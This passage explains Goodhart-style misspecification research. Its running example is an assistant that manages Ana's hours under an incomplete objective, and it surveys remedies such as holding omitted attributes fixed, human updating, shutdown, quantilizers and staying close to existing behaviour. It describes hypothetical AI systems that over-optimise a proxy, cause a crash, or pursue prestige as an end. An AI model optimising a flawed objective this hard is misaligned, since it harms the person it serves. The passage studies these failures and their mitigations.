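For example, suppose the true value is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), where x + y can't exceed 0 and either number can be negative. When x and y are both 0, the value is −2. If the robot cares only about x, it will raise x and lower y by the same amount. The value falls to about −3 when x reaches 1, −20 when it reaches 3 and −148 when it reaches 5. It can keep falling indefinitely unless y has a lower limit. If the true value were simply x + y, the condition would fail, and the same trade would do no harm.

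The condition holds if, among other things, each additional unit of an attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it uses, than the one before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but include only two of these in its objective. Whichever two they choose, optimisation eventually leaves the designers worse off than at the start.

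### Ways to limit the damage

One remedy is for the assistant to keep every attribute that its model omits at the present level, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. If Ana has 40 hours of work, 50 hours of company and 10 unused hours, and the model omits company, the assistant can safely give the unused hours to work. But if she has no unused hours, it can't add work without taking hours from company. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to leave a large and unknown set of attributes unchanged.

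Alternatively, the person could watch what happens and keep updating the objective. This doesn't work with a robot that may destroy a great deal of something omitted for a tiny gain elsewhere, and the only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. But suppose the robot wastes nothing. Its objective should then include the attributes to which the person is most sensitive, where the sensitivity of attribute i is

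(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

The top of the fraction is how much a little more of the attribute adds to her utility, and the bottom is how much of the available resources that increase uses. With this objective, small enough gains in the robot's score always benefit her. At 40 hours of work, Ana's sensitivity is 1/(2√40) ≈ 0.079 for work and 1/(2√60) ≈ 0.065 for company, so work is the right objective. At 50 hours the two are equal, and the assistant should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeated updates keep raising the person's utility if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. If the robot also leaves omitted attributes unchanged, and its objective always includes the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, it eventually reaches the best possible state.

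These remedies are hard to use for someone who is unaware of her goals. Ana can't compare her sensitivity to work with her sensitivity to company if she doesn't know that company matters to her. She might notice that her life is getting worse, but the change is slight at first. She loses only 0.07 by going from 50 to 60 hours of work, and she doesn't lose 0.5 until she reaches about 75 hours. By then she may blame the work itself. Regular checks protect her only if she can feel the loss and reverse it in time.

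### Other errors and weaker optimisation

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that optimising an imperfect objective too far often made things worse in tests across a wide range of simulated environments.

A model can also be wrong if it includes everything a person cares about but describes too simply how it all fits together. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider too few kinds of objective.

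Cross and colleagues show that small errors of other kinds can be disastrous too. In one of their examples, two trains approach a junction. The best outcome is for both to go straight, and if both turn they will crash. A model could value the other three outcomes correctly but give the crash the highest value, and a powerful enough optimiser would then cause the crash. In general, if people value some outcomes more than others and no outcome is perfect, one error is enough for a disaster. If some outcomes are perfect, the model has to be wrong about all of them and at least one other, because otherwise the optimiser might choose a perfect outcome. These results don't show that most nearly correct models are disastrous.

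*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a model that assigns some intrinsic value to something a person wants only as a means. For example, Ana might want prestige only because it impresses her father. If the model counts prestige as valuable in itself, even slightly, an assistant using this model might keep collecting prestige for her without ever using it to impress him.

Since the harm comes partly from optimising too hard, some researchers propose optimising less. Cross and colleagues mention quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of the options instead of taking the one with the highest score. Suppose every division of Ana's 100 hours is equally available, and the assistant picks at random from the tenth that score highest. She will then work between 90 and 100 hours, and the true value will average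 about 11.9, which is better than the 10 she gets from full optimisation but well below the 14.07 she started with.

An assistant could also stay close to what Ana already does. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) shows that, under certain conditions, the true gain from a change is at least the gain in the model's score minus a penalty for departing from existing behaviour. Sometimes this doesn't guarantee that any change will be an improvement, and the assistant can then only avoid doing harm. This caution suits someone who doesn't know all her goals, because her habits may already serve some she is unaware of. Ana, for example, was spending 60 hours a month with other people before anyone asked her what she wanted.
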